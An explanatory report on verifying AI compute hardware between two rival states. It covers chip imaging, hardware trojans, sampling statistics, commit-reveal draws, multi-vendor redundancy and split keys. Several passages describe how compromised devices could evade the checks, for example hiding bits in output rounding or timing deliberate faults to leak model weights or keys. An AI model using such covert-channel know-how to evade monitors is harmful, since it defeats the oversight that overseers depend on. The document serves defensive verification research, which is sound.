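Huang's own chip follows most of this advice. *Baochip-1x* on bunniestudios describes a small security processor that TSMC makes in a 22 nm process, with a 350 MHz RISC-V core, two megabytes of working memory and a package suited to IRIS. But the engineers ground the back of the 22 nm chip in Huang's early pictures without polishing it, and polishing would give sharper images. The infrared picture of the finished Baochip shows the same number of memory blocks as the source code.

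Huang has published the RTL for everything he counts as computing on data. The bus, the physical USB circuits, the clock generator, the voltage regulators and the input and output pads remain closed. He compares these parts to wires, because data should pass through them unchanged, but concedes that nobody can definitively rule out a back door in them. The bus would worry A and B most, since it carries data between the processor and other parts of the chip.

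The silicon also contains a closed processor, a proprietary Arm core. The company Crossbar was designing the chip around that core, and Huang put his RISC-V core into unused space on it to avoid paying for his own masks. The two firms can sell the same silicon as different products by switching off a different processor in each. A rival would want evidence that nothing could switch the Arm core back on.

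The first production chips reached Huang in May 2026, and the first evaluation boards left the factory on 26 June, according to *Dabao Boards Are En Route & New BIO Tools!* (2026). Vedhathiri reports in *DEFCON 34's Badge Had a Hackable Open-Source Chip* that the electronic badge at the hacker conference DEF CON in August was based on the chip. Antipov (2026) writes in *Хакеры на DEF CON бесплатно получат 27 тысяч железных ключей безопасности* that 27,000 free security keys were planned for the conference. The Baochip therefore shows that a company can sell a chip that buyers can partly inspect without breaking it. A and B could use a similar chip to hold keys and sign reports, but not to run the model.

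### X-ray ptychography

X-rays have much shorter wavelengths than infrared light and can show the wiring in every layer. The most detailed method, ptychography, computes the picture from the way the chip scatters the beam. A narrow X-ray beam illuminates one small spot after another, and each spot overlaps its neighbours. A detector records the scattering pattern from each spot. Write O for the effect of the chip on the beam, P for the shape of the beam, rⱼ for its position at spot j and F for the Fourier transform, which converts an image into its scattering pattern. The detector measures the intensity

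Iⱼ = | F[ P(r − rⱼ) × O(r) ] |²

Squaring discards the phase, the relative timing of the waves, so the software cannot calculate the image directly. It starts with a guess for O and P, calculates the patterns that guess would produce, and corrects the guess where those patterns differ from the measured ones. It repeats this until a single image fits all the patterns. The overlap is essential because it means the image of each part of the chip has to agree with several measurements. Repeating the scan from many angles produces a three-dimensional image.

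Holler and colleagues demonstrated this at the Swiss Light Source in a 2017 paper in *Nature*. They reached a resolution of about 15 nanometres on samples that included a piece of a 22 nm Intel processor, but they had to cut the piece out first. In a 2019 paper in *Nature Electronics*, they changed the angle of the scan to image a flat chip at about 19 nanometres without cutting a piece out of it. By 2024, researchers at the same facility had reached about 4 nanometres on a very small sample.

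Speed is a greater obstacle than resolution. Huang says that scanning "20 cubic microns" takes about three hours. If he means a cube 20 microns on each side, scanning one square millimetre of a chip would take about ten months, and an 800-square-millimetre processor almost 700 years. If he means the volume literally, the scan would take far longer. Newer equipment may be much faster, but inspectors would probably have to scan only selected areas. At the faster of the two rates, a 0.1-by-0.1-millimetre patch of a security block would take about three days.

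The method also needs a synchrotron, a building-sized particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Only a few suitable ones exist, so the chip would have to travel to one and back. X-rays can damage transistors without visibly changing their structure. Before relying on the method, A and B would have to show that a chip still works properly after the dose needed for a detailed image.

### Lasers and magnetic fields

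Photographs show how a chip is built, but inspectors can also measure its electrical state. *Trojan Awakener* (Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik, 2021) uses laser logic state imaging. Inspectors stop the chip's clock, vary its supply voltage slightly at a fixed frequency, and scan a laser across its back. The varying voltage changes the number of free charges in transistors that are switched on, which changes how much light they reflect. The reflected light therefore shows which transistors are on, even in a trojan that is waiting for its trigger.

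The team tested three field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits users can change by loading a new configuration. Two came from Xilinx, in 28 and 20 nm processes, and the third was a 28 nm chip from Microchip. By comparing images taken before and after a change, the team detected alterations as small as a single logic gate and changes in signal routing.

This sensitivity depends on a reference image of a chip known to be clean, taken with the clock stopped at the same point. A and B have no such chip. They could compare several chips from one batch, but this would miss a trojan present in all of them. The laser can read an FPGA's circuit from the memory cells that store it, whereas an AI processor's circuit is fixed. For chips with fixed circuits, Krachenfels and colleagues only discuss how the method might work.

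The laser can also read secrets. Earlier researchers used the same technique to extract a key from a microcontroller's memory. If A's inspectors examined a chip that already held its attestation key, B could accuse them of copying the key, and A would have the same worry about B's inspectors. Both sides would therefore want the laser inspection done before provisioning.

Ashok and colleagues looked for trojans by measuring magnetic fields. Currents in a chip produce weak fields, and a trojan changes their pattern because its circuits also draw current. The researchers placed a thin diamond, four millimetres on each side, on a Xilinx FPGA. The diamond contained tiny defects that glow red under green laser light and respond to magnetic fields. A camera recorded the glow as a map of 600 by 600 pixels, each about six microns wide. Averaging for one to five minutes gave a clear enough signal.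 A neural network then sorted the maps into groups without labels showing which circuits had trojans.

The method detected trojans whose trigger circuits made up as little as 0.5% of the logic. In a block the size of Caliptra, that would be about 8,200 gates, and a dangerous trojan could be much smaller. The study excluded analog trojans, dopant changes and alterations that only reroute wires. Sorting chips into groups does not require a chip known to be clean, but Krachenfels and colleagues note that this type of analysis works only if at least one chip in the set is unaltered. The factory could defeat it by putting the same trojan in every chip.

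| Method | Finest detail | Time | Equipment | Does the chip survive? | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayering and SEM, for comparison | Individual vias | About 37 hours per mm² for the lowest layers at 28 nm | Electron microscope and preparation laboratory | No | Shown in a laboratory |
| IRIS | About 1 micron | Seconds per mm² | Modified camera, microscope and infrared lamps | Yes | Shown in a laboratory; a chip designed for it has shipped |
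| X-ray ptychography | About 4 to 19 nanometres | Months per mm² at Huang's more favourable rate | Synchrotron | Only if it needs no cutting and tolerates the X-rays | Shown in a laboratory |
| Laser logic state imaging | State of single transistors | Several images per chip, each with the clock stopped | Laser microscope costing about $1 million | Yes | Shown in a laboratory, on FPGAs |
| Magnetic-field imaging | About 6 microns | 1 to 5 minutes for an area of about 16 mm² | Diamond sensor, laser, microwave source and camera | Yes, but the test required opening the package | Shown in a laboratory, on an FPGA |

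### From the inspected chip to the installed one

Most of these methods require a laboratory, so somebody could swap the chip on its way to B's data centre. Inspectors therefore need a way to confirm that the chip that arrives is the one they inspected.

One option is a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences that even the factory cannot control. The memory cells of a chip, for example, settle into a pattern of ones and zeros when the power comes on, and most cells settle the same way each time. Inspectors could record this pattern as r in the laboratory and read it again as r′ after installation. They would accept the chip if

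(number of bits in which r and r′ differ) / (total number of bits) ≤ t

The threshold t allows for noise. Readings from two different chips should ideally differ in about half of their bits, and repeated readings from one chip should differ in far fewer.

Anyone who obtains a recorded pattern could build a substitute chip that stores it and returns it on request. Some PUFs accept so many different inputs that nobody can record every output, but attackers have trained software to predict the outputs of several such designs. A fake chip could also relay each input to the genuine chip in another room. A chip that gets its root secret from a PUF, as PUFsecurity's product does, would need a separate PUF for identification, because inspectors who recorded the first PUF's output could calculate the chip's keys.

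The ridges that grinding leaves on the back of a chip appear in infrared pictures, and inspectors might be able to use their random pattern as a fingerprint to recognise an individual chip. This fingerprint does not depend on the chip's own circuits. However, polishing the chip for a better image would remove most of the ridges, and a heat sink would cover them. Even a perfect match would only identify the piece of silicon. It would not reveal a probe on the board or a small change made to the circuit since the inspection.

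Seals protect the package or the enclosure around a board. Huang is sceptical of commercial seals because anyone can buy most kinds of tamper-evident tape by the roll on grey markets, and holograms and serial numbers are easy to copy. Seals made with glitter or paper fibres have a random pattern that is much harder to reproduce, but few companies use them and inspectors lack standard tools for checking them. B's technicians would also have to break the seal for repairs, with A's inspectors present each time.

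Continuous custody means representatives of both sides stay with the chip from the inspection until its installation. This requires no special technology, but a single lapse is enough to undermine it. According to Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, the Baochip's wafers went back and forth between two companies for testing and packaging, and sat on a receiving dock for about a week after each transfer. To avoid a lapse, inspectors from A and B would have had to guard them there too.

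IRIS reduces the need for custody before installation, because inspectors can photograph the chip on its board in B's data centre and do so again on later visits, though they would have to remove the heat sink each time. At a resolution of one micron, two chips of the same design look almost identical, so inspectors could confirm the type of chip from the picture, but not that it was the one they had examined in the laboratory.

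## How much a random sample of chips can show

Because delayering destroys chips and the most detailed scans are slow, inspectors from A and B could closely examine only some of the chips in a delivery. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests publishing the design of the processor that guards each AI chip and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. If the scans match the design, how much they show about the unscanned chips depends mainly on how many chips an attacker would need to alter.

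### The chance of drawing an altered chip

Suppose a delivery contains N chips, K of them have a trojan, and inspectors draw n at random. Assume for now that they recognise every altered chip they examine. Write C(x, y) for the number of ways to choose y items from x. There are C(N, n) possible samples, all equally likely, and C(N − K, n) of them contain only clean chips. The chance of catching at least one altered chip is therefore

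P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

This is an application of what statisticians call the hypergeometric distribution. A simpler version works when the sample is a small part of the delivery. Each draw then has almost the same chance, p = K/N, of picking an altered chip, and all n draws miss with a chance of about (1 − p)ⁿ. So

P ≈ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a delivery of 10,000 chips, the two formulas give nearly the same results:

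| Altered chips | Chance of catching one with 300 inspected (exact) | Same, by the approximation | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.3% | 95.1% | About 290 |
| 10 | 26.3% | 25.9% | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 9,500 |

If all 300 chips turn out clean, the inspectors have good evidence that fewer than 100 of the 10,000 are altered, but poor evidence that fewer than ten are.

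The approximation depends on the total number of chips, N, only through p, the fraction with a trojan. If 1% of a million chips had a trojan, 300 inspections would again catch at least one about 95% of the time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies the same formula to records of a data centre's network traffic. If 0.1% of the records are false, an auditor who checks 3,200 at random has a 96% chance of finding a false one. Checking a record leaves it intact, so thousands of checks are practical for the auditor but not for inspectors who destroy each chip by delayering it.

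### When one altered chip is enough

If someone adds a trojan to the layout before the foundry makes the masks, the trojan normally ends up in every chip, and inspectors can find it by examining a few. But a foundry can use a second set of masks to put the trojan in only some of the chips. Ashok and colleagues explain that this makes sense whenever the attack is worth more than the masks cost. The foundry does not have to keep track of which chips it altered, because one trigger can later activate the trojan in all of them.

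In *TPAD*, Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015) calculate how much of a batch inspectors must destroy for a 99% chance of detecting a trojan when 0.05% of the chips have one. They give 8% for a batch of 100,000, which contains 50 altered chips, and 58% for a batch of 10,000, which contains five. (The exact formula gives slightly higher figures, about 9% and 60%.) If only one chip in 10,000 were altered, inspectors would have to destroy 99% of the batch for the same chance of detection.

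The number of altered chips an attacker needs depends on the goal. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that a state would have to compromise many chips to evade rules on training AI models, but perhaps only one to steal a powerful model. They propose thorough tests on one finished device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices were altered, these tests would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If only one were altered, the chance would be 0.1%. (Their footnote mislabels the formula for the 63% figure as the chance of missing all 1,000.)

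Aarne and Petrie also suggest that inspectors could save money by imaging only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged one in ten, their chance of finding at least one of 1,000 devices with a trojan visible only in images would fall from 63% to about 10%. Sampling is the last of several safeguards in the plan, after continuous supervision of the factory and independent tests of every guarding processor.

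Baker and colleagues suggest that states could build small, jointly secured clusters of computers to check each other's claims. Suppose such a cluster has 200 devices, one of which has been altered. If inspectors take apart 20 at random, they have a 10% chance of catching it. To reach 95%, they would have to destroy 190 devices, leaving ten for the cluster. Sampling is therefore much better at protecting a large fleet, where a cheat needs many altered chips, than a small cluster, where one may be enough to leak B's weights.

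If inspectors took 20 devices from the cluster every year and replaced them with clean ones, they would have a 65% chance of finding the altered one within ten years. Such sampling helps A more than B, whose weights might have leaked by then.

A and B could improve their odds of catching an altered device by choosing the cluster's devices at random from a much larger delivery. Aarne and Petrie recommend random allocation to customers so that nobody can arrange to buy a compromised batch. If the cluster's 200 devices came from a delivery of 10,000, a dishonest factory would have to alter about 35 to have an even chance of getting at least one into the cluster. A random sample of 300 from the same delivery would then catch at least one altered device about two times in three. This works only against alterations made before the allocation, because someone who tampers with the finished cluster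 needs to replace only one device.

### When inspectors overlook a trojan

Real inspectors sometimes examine an altered chip and miss the change. If they recognise an altered chip with probability d, each draw leads to a discovery with probability p × d, and the formula becomes

P ≈ 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

In the delivery with 100 altered chips among 10,000, if d is 0.5, roughly the rate at which Puschner's team first found replaced cells at 28 nm, 300 inspections have a 78% chance of finding an altered chip instead of 95%. Doubling the sample to 600 brings the chance back to 95%. But if d is zero, P is zero for every n. If two cells look identical in photographs, inspectors who rely on photographs could take apart the whole delivery without finding that one had been exchanged for the other.

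The formula also assumes that missing a change on one chip does not make inspectors more likely to miss it on the next. That is reasonable if misses are caused by dust on a sample, but not if they are caused by a trojan designed to defeat the microscope. Suppose inspectors think there is a 50% chance that their method always reveals the attacker's change and a 50% chance that it never does. The average detection rate is again 0.5, but their chance of success is only half of 95%, or about 48%, and a larger sample cannot raise it above 50%.

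A second method with different blind spots can do more than a larger sample. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that no single countermeasure protects chips sufficiently and argue for several layers of defence. Inspectors could run electrical tests on each drawn chip before delayering it. If the two methods miss changes independently, with detection rates d₁ and d₂, their combined rate is

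d = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

Even a weak inspection method can do better than a small sample if it leaves the chips working. In the 200-device cluster, a method that recognised the altered device 30% of the time would have a 30% chance of finding it if inspectors checked all 200 devices, compared with a 10% chance from perfectly delayering 20.

### A draw that neither side can rig

These calculations fail if anyone can influence which chips the inspectors draw. A would not trust B to choose, and B would not trust A. Cankaya and colleagues face a similar problem with random numbers in network traffic, because whoever controlled the numbers could hide messages in them. Their solution is a "coin-flip" protocol, in which each side commits to a value before seeing the other's. A and B could adapt it to chips:

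1. The supplier gives both sides a final list of serial numbers. Inspectors from both sides record a physical fingerprint of every chip and lock the chips in a store that they guard together.
2. A secretly picks a long random number a, and B picks b. Each sends the other a hash of its own name and number, H("A" ‖ a) or H("B" ‖ b).
3. Once both hashes have arrived, A and B reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's number against the hash.
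4. Both sides compute r = a ⊕ b. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 wherever the two numbers have different bits and 0 wherever they agree.
5. For every serial number s, both sides compute H(r ‖ s). The n chips with the smallest results form the sample.
6. Guards from both sides escort those chips to the laboratories.

If at least one side picks its number at random and keeps it secret until step 3, the other side cannot predict r. Without the hashes, B could wait for A's number and then choose b to produce any r it liked. The names stop B from copying A's hash, waiting for A to reveal a, and then revealing the same number, which would always make r zero and let B know the sample in advance.

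The order of the first two steps is just as important, because a supplier that could still edit the list after learning r would give its altered chips serial numbers that the draw had not selected. A supplier that learned the draw before manufacture, perhaps by stealing both numbers, could leave the 300 selected chips unaltered and put a trojan in the other 9,700, and the inspectors would find nothing however good their microscopes were.

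Swapping chips after the draw has the same effect. The supplier could replace the selected chips with clean ones on the way to the laboratory, or let inspectors examine the real sample and then replace some of the remaining chips with compromised ones. Inspectors therefore must fingerprint all 10,000 chips before the draw and check the fingerprints again at the laboratory and after installation.

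The side that reveals its number second still has an advantage, because it learns the result first and can refuse to continue. A supplier that could cancel draws without consequence would repeat them until the sample missed its altered chips. It could also claim that a chip it didn't want inspected was lost in transit. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) addresses a similar problem in joint computations and requires that a party that merely stops almost never be labelled a cheat. A and B could follow that principle by rejecting the whole delivery after an unfinished draw or a lost chip, without accusing anyone.

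Each side would also want its own laboratory to examine some of the chips, since a dishonest laboratory could report an altered chip as clean. If A and B split the 300 chips equally, B could rely only on the 150 in its own laboratory, and its chance of catching at least one of 100 altered chips would fall from 95% to 78%. To get back to 95%, each side would need its own 300 chips, doubling the number destroyed, or both would have to watch all the work in a joint laboratory.

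### Deterring a cheat who fears discovery

Even a small chance of discovery might stop a state from cheating. Cryptographers use the term covert adversary for a party that is willing to break the rules in any way but fears getting caught. As *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) explains, a protocol designed for such adversaries has to detect cheating only with a given probability, on the assumption that the risk of a penalty is enough to deter them. Write q for the chance of detection, L for the penalty and G for the gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay if

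q × L > G

With the 10% chance of detection in the cluster example, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain to deter cheating. If inspectors find the trojan before anyone uses the chip, the cheat also loses the gain, so the penalty only has to be more than nine times the gain. *Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications* (2017) suggests that catching cheats one time in ten can be secure enough in many political, social and business settings. This assumes that the parties have enough to lose if they are caught, which may not be true of two states competing over AI.

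The model is more convincing for large-scale cheating. A state that needs 100 altered chips in a delivery of 10,000 faces a 95% chance of detection from 300 inspections, so a penalty only slightly larger than the gain should deter it. Deterrence depends on the chance of detection the cheat expects, so a state might also refrain because it suspects its rival's laboratory is better than published research suggests.

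False alarms weaken deterrence because they make a penalty harder to justify. If inspectors wrongly report a trojan in one of every 1,000 clean chips, they have a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a sample of 300, and a higher chance in a larger sample. If one delivery in 20 contained 100 altered chips and the other 19 were clean, about five of every six deliveries that raised an alarm would be clean. Laboratories would therefore have to stop at a suspicious spot and let the other side examine it before removing another layer.

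Even if the trojan is genuine, B can also avoid the penalty by denying responsibility. The discovery proves that somebody altered the chip, but not who did it. Some cryptographic protocols are publicly verifiable, meaning that honest parties can produce a certificate that proves to outsiders who cheated. *PRETTINESS* (2026), which describes a system for managing digital credentials, relies on this property and assumes that its server will not cheat if others could prove it to a third party. Finding a trojan does not provide such a certificate. If A had only an even chance of proving B's guilt after a discovery, the penalty in the cluster example would have to be more than 20 times the gain.

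A and B could agree in advance that whoever supplies a chip is held responsible for any trojan in it. The supplier could then no longer avoid responsibility by blaming the foundry, but its rival could frame the supplier by bribing a factory worker to plant a trojan.

The gain from a single theft can also last for years. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) analyses groups that could leak a secret and finds that the cost of leaking deters them only if it is at least as large as everything they would gain, including later benefits. Write v₀ for the benefit in the first year, v₁ for the benefit in the second, and so on, and δ for how much a benefit counts if it comes a year later. The total gain is

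G = v₀ + δv₁ + δ²v₂ + …

If the benefit stayed the same every year and δ were 0.9, the total would be ten times the first year's benefit. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than 100 times one year's benefit. Stolen model weights lose value as better models appear, so the multiple would probably be smaller, unless the thief used the weights to gain a lasting lead.

Perhaps no penalty would deter a state that expects one theft to give it a decisive military advantage, because its rival might no longer be able to punish it. A state that already plans to leave the agreement also has little to fear from exposure. In either case, the inspectors would have to find the altered chip before it went into use, and in the 200-device cluster they would fail nine times in ten.

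## Dividing trust between devices: redundancy across vendors and split keys

Random sampling will usually miss a single altered device in a small cluster. A and B could instead arrange their equipment so that one altered device cannot do much harm. They can protect the score by running the test on devices from different suppliers and comparing the results. They can also split a secret key between devices so that no device ever holds all of it. Each side can then rely on hardware it chose itself.

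### How many honest devices a comparison needs

Suppose A and B each supply a computer, and both computers run the agreed test on B's model. If the model fails but B's computer reports a pass, A's computer reports a failure, and the mismatch shows that something is wrong. With any number of devices, one that reports correctly is enough to expose a false pass, provided all of them must agree.

The mismatch does not show which computer is wrong. With three devices, A and B could accept the majority's answer, but two dishonest devices would then outvote the honest one. If f devices are dishonest, it takes f + 1 devices in total to expose a false result and 2f + 1 to outvote it.

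Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, mention the Boeing 777, whose flight computer runs each calculation on three processors and takes a majority vote. An aircraft needs an answer immediately, and its designers worry mainly about parts that fail by accident. A and B can wait, but they have to worry about collusion. If each of three devices independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, there is a 2.8% chance that at least two are, which is enough to control a majority vote, but only a 0.1% chance that all three are, which is what it would take to falsify a unanimous result.

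Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes at least three small clusters in B's data centre, with separate supply chains, hardware and software. A trusts one, B trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. No result leaves the room until all three clusters agree, because under a majority vote B would need only the third party's help to pass a model that A's cluster had failed. Requiring unanimity also means that any one cluster can block a result.

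Whoever controls the comparison of the outputs controls the result. Aarne and Petrie consider using two guarding chips, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ, but both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the comparison. In Cankaya's design, each side's equipment receives copies of the other outputs and compares them itself.

To settle a disagreement, A and B could use refereed delegation, which *Verde* (2025) adapts to neural networks. The computers commit to fingerprints of their intermediate results, and a referee searches for the first step at which they differ, halving the range each time. Finding one step among a million takes about 20 comparisons. The referee then repeats only that step, so it can be a much slower computer. But the step's inputs may include some of B's weights, so B would have to trust the referee to keep them secret.

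### Outputs that match to the last bit

A comparison is useful only if honest devices always agree, and AI processors often do not. They round after every calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up.

An AI processor divides a long sum among many cores. The order in which it combines the pieces depends on its design, its software and the number of requests it handles at once. Two uncompromised computers may therefore get results that differ in the last digits. When two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the computer picks, and the text after it may then differ too.

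A and B could ignore small differences, but a dishonest device could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a device could still hide about 0.1 bits per token even if a verifier repeated the computation with the same random choices. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every output.

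*Verde* includes RepOps, a library that always adds numbers in the same order and covers the operations needed for the Llama family of models. Running a program on two computers at least doubles the compute required, and *Verde* puts the total, including RepOps, at less than ten times that of a single ordinary run. But RepOps is written for Nvidia's CUDA software, so these results do not show that chips from unrelated vendors would produce matching outputs.

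Cankaya would let B use its normal fast software and record everything that affects rounding: the type of processor, the exact weights, the software versions, how B divided the work among processors, and the batch size (the number of requests a processor handles together). Only the batch size changes while a model is running. Another computer can then do the additions in the original order, even on different hardware. Cankaya reports doing this for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, with an emulator not yet optimised for speed.

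Repeating a computation exactly on identical hardware is closer to commercial use. Cankaya and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which in 2026 published deterministic routines for its V4 model that apparently lose little speed. A and B need identical results from different hardware, which is harder.

### Compromises with a shared cause

Three devices give much less protection if one attacker or one flaw can compromise them all. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Write p for the chance that a device is compromised, n for the number of devices and β for the share of compromises that affect every device at once. The chance that all n are compromised is roughly

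P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If each of three devices has a probability p = 0.1 of being compromised, the probability P that all three are compromised is 0.001 when every compromise is independent. If a tenth of compromises have a cause shared by all the devices, P is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.011, more than ten times as high. Adding devices then hardly reduces P, which is still about 1% with ten devices, compared with one in ten billion if every compromise were independent.

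Mavroudis and colleagues use the simpler formula 1 − pᵏ for the chance that at least one of k devices is sound. They point out that cost grows in proportion to the number of devices while security improves exponentially, but this depends on the devices being independent. For A and B, several shared causes are plausible:

| Shared cause | How it could affect devices from different vendors | What would separate the devices |
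|---|---|---|
| Foundry | One factory makes chips for competing companies, and an insider alters all of them | Factories under different control |
| Design tools | Several companies use the same software, which adds a circuit to each layout | Tools from unrelated suppliers |
| Licensed blocks | Each chip contains the same supplier's memory controller | Blocks that different teams designed independently |
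| Firmware | All the devices run the same code, with the same flaw | Programs that different teams wrote from one specification |
| Government | A state gives secret orders to every vendor in its territory | At least one vendor outside that state's reach |

Chips from different vendors can still share a cause of failure. Nvidia and AMD compete in AI processors, for example, but both have their chips made by TSMC. A shared open design can create the same problem. If several vendors put Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, in their chips, reviewers have only one design to study, but any flaw they miss is in all the chips.

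Vendors can also make the same bad choice separately. In October 2025, Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* reported two attacks, Battering RAM and Wiretap, that broke both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP enclaves. Both attacks used an interposer, a small circuit placed between a processor and its memory. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a third attack, TEE.fail, also defeats Intel's newer TDX enclaves and Nvidia's GPU protection.

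All three attacks exploit deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data into the same ciphertext under a given key. An attacker can therefore recognise repeated values, or copy old ciphertext and restore it later. The attacks require physical access to the machine, which B has in its own data centre. If A compared results from an Intel enclave and an AMD enclave there, B's technicians might be able to defeat both with similar equipment.

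A can avoid some of this uncertainty by supplying one of the devices itself. It then needs to trust only that device, because a unanimous result cannot be false if that device reports correctly. But the device sits in B's building, so A must also be confident that nobody has altered it since installation.

### Why comparing results does not keep secrets

B's weights are more likely to leak if the test runs on several devices, as in the multi-vendor audits that Schnabl and colleagues suggest. If each of three devices independently has a 10% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Mavroudis and colleagues criticise earlier designs that simply repeat a computation on several chips, because those designs do not protect confidential data.

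A's own computer makes the problem worse for B. A trusts it more than any other device, but B trusts it least, and it would have B's weights in its memory. Cankaya's design assumes that this computer may be hostile and lets B check everything the computer sends.

B uses an optical splitter to check what A's computer sends. In its simplest form, a splitter is two or more glass fibres fused together so that light from one also enters the others. It has no circuits in which to hide a trojan, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. If inspectors want to cut it open, technicians can replace it with a spare. When A's computer sends a result, the splitter gives B an exact copy of the signal. B compares this copy with the result it has calculated on its own computer, so it would notice any extra bits.

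A hostile computer could also hide information in the light, for example by slightly changing its wavelength or the timing of the pulses. To remove both kinds of hidden message, B adds a relay that turns the light into an electrical signal and back into new light, and sends the bits on in batches or at random times.

B's relay could alter the score, so a second splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to A's computer, which can detect any change. But the computer can reach A only through that relay, and Cankaya leaves open how it could raise an alarm securely.

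A hostile computer can still leak information by making deliberate mistakes. If it returns a wrong result, the comparison fails and nothing leaves the room, but A learns that a failure occurred. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and suggests that A and B agree on a maximum number of faults before starting an investigation. A fault can carry more than one bit if the computer can choose when to fail. For example, it could send ten bits by choosing which of 1,024 scheduled checks to spoil. Twenty-six such faults would be enough to leak a 256-bit key, while leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 800 billion.

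The limit on faults therefore protects the weights much better than it protects a key. Radio signals and power lines could also leak information. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter here, and expects guards to watch this room much more closely than the rest of the data centre. The equipment might fit in three server racks, which would make the room easier to watch.

### A fast processor that never sees the expected answer

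A also needs a computer that is both trustworthy and fast enough to run a large model. A may be able to build and verify a small circuit, but a modern AI processor has far too many parts for that. Cankaya divides the work between a small device that A trusts, called the instructor, and an ordinary AI processor that A does not trust, called the executor.

Suppose B claims that its model produced a certain output from a certain input. The instructor receives the whole claim but passes only the model and the input to the executor. The executor runs the model and returns the result, which the instructor compares with the claimed output. If the executor knew the claimed output, a trojan could return it without running the model. Because the executor never receives that output, it can reliably match a true claim only by doing the computation.

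This defence fails if the original computer and the executor contain the same trojan. If a hidden circuit in one type of GPU turns every failed test into a pass, B's GPU and A's GPU both report a pass, even though A's GPU did not receive the expected answer. A would want an executor from a different supply chain, and would then need the slower emulation to make the outputs match. The executor also holds the weights while it works, so it must be able to communicate only through the instructor.

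A research project called TrustGuard uses a similar division of labour. Its small checking circuit, the sentry, repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back the output until it has verified the steps behind it. Cankaya puts the prototype's source code at 3,543 lines, few enough that a formal proof might be practical. Researchers tested TrustGuard in simulation and built the sentry on an FPGA. A and B would need a sentry on each side, because TrustGuard assumes that everyone trusts the same one. Nobody has yet built Cankaya's full system.

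### Splitting a key between devices

Copies of a model multiply the chances of a leak, but the shares of a split key do not, because a single share is useless. Take the four-bit key 1011. A computer picks four random bits, say 0110, as A's share, and calculates B's share with XOR:

1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101

XORing the two shares recovers the key (0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011). B's share alone gives no information about the key, because each of the 16 possible keys corresponds to exactly one share that A could hold, and all of A's possible shares are equally likely. A faster computer therefore would not help an attacker who has only B's share.

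If either share is lost, however, so is the key. A threshold scheme solves this by creating n shares, any k of which are enough. For two out of three, the key s becomes the starting point of a straight line:

f(x) = s + ax (mod p)

Here a is random, p is a prime number, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Let s = 11, which is 1011 in binary, a = 5 and p = 17. The shares are f(1) = 16, f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 9. Any two points fix the line. The first two holders, for example, can calculate

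s = 2 × f(1) − f(2) = 32 − 4 = 28 = 11 (mod 17)

A single point leaves every value of s equally likely. For a higher threshold k, the scheme uses a curve that takes k points to determine.

The computer that splits the key holds all of it and could keep a copy. A and B would do better with joint key generation, in which each device makes its own share and the whole key never exists in one place. Some signature and decryption schemes also let the devices use the key in parts, without assembling it. A signature made this way is called a threshold signature, and a verifier can check it with a single public key.

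### Myst, a board of 120 smart cards

Mavroudis and colleagues built a device of this kind, called Myst. It is a circuit board with 120 programmable smart cards in 40 groups of three. The cards in each group come from different manufacturers. An FPGA passes messages between the cards and a host computer that requests signatures and decryptions. The team assumed that an attacker could read and change all these messages, control the FPGA and put trojans in some of the cards.

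The cards use an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure with a public starting point G. Anyone who knows a number x can calculate xG, but nobody can practically recover x from xG. Three cards create a joint key as follows:

1. Each card i picks a secret random number xᵢ and calculates Yᵢ = xᵢG.
2. It sends the other cards a hash of Yᵢ.
3. Once all the hashes have arrived, the cards reveal their Yᵢ and check them against the hashes.
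4. They add the results to get the public key, Y = Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃.

The private key is x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, but no card calculates this sum. Without the hashes, the third card could wait for Y₁ and Y₂, generate a number z and send Y₃ = zG − Y₁ − Y₂. The public key would then be zG, and that card alone would hold the whole private key, z.

To encrypt a message m, a sender picks a random r and calculates C₁ = rG and C₂ = m + rY. Each card returns −xᵢC₁, and the host adds the three replies to C₂:

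C₂ − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)C₁ = m + rY − xrG = m

The last step works because Y = xG. The shares stay on the cards, but the host sees the decrypted message.

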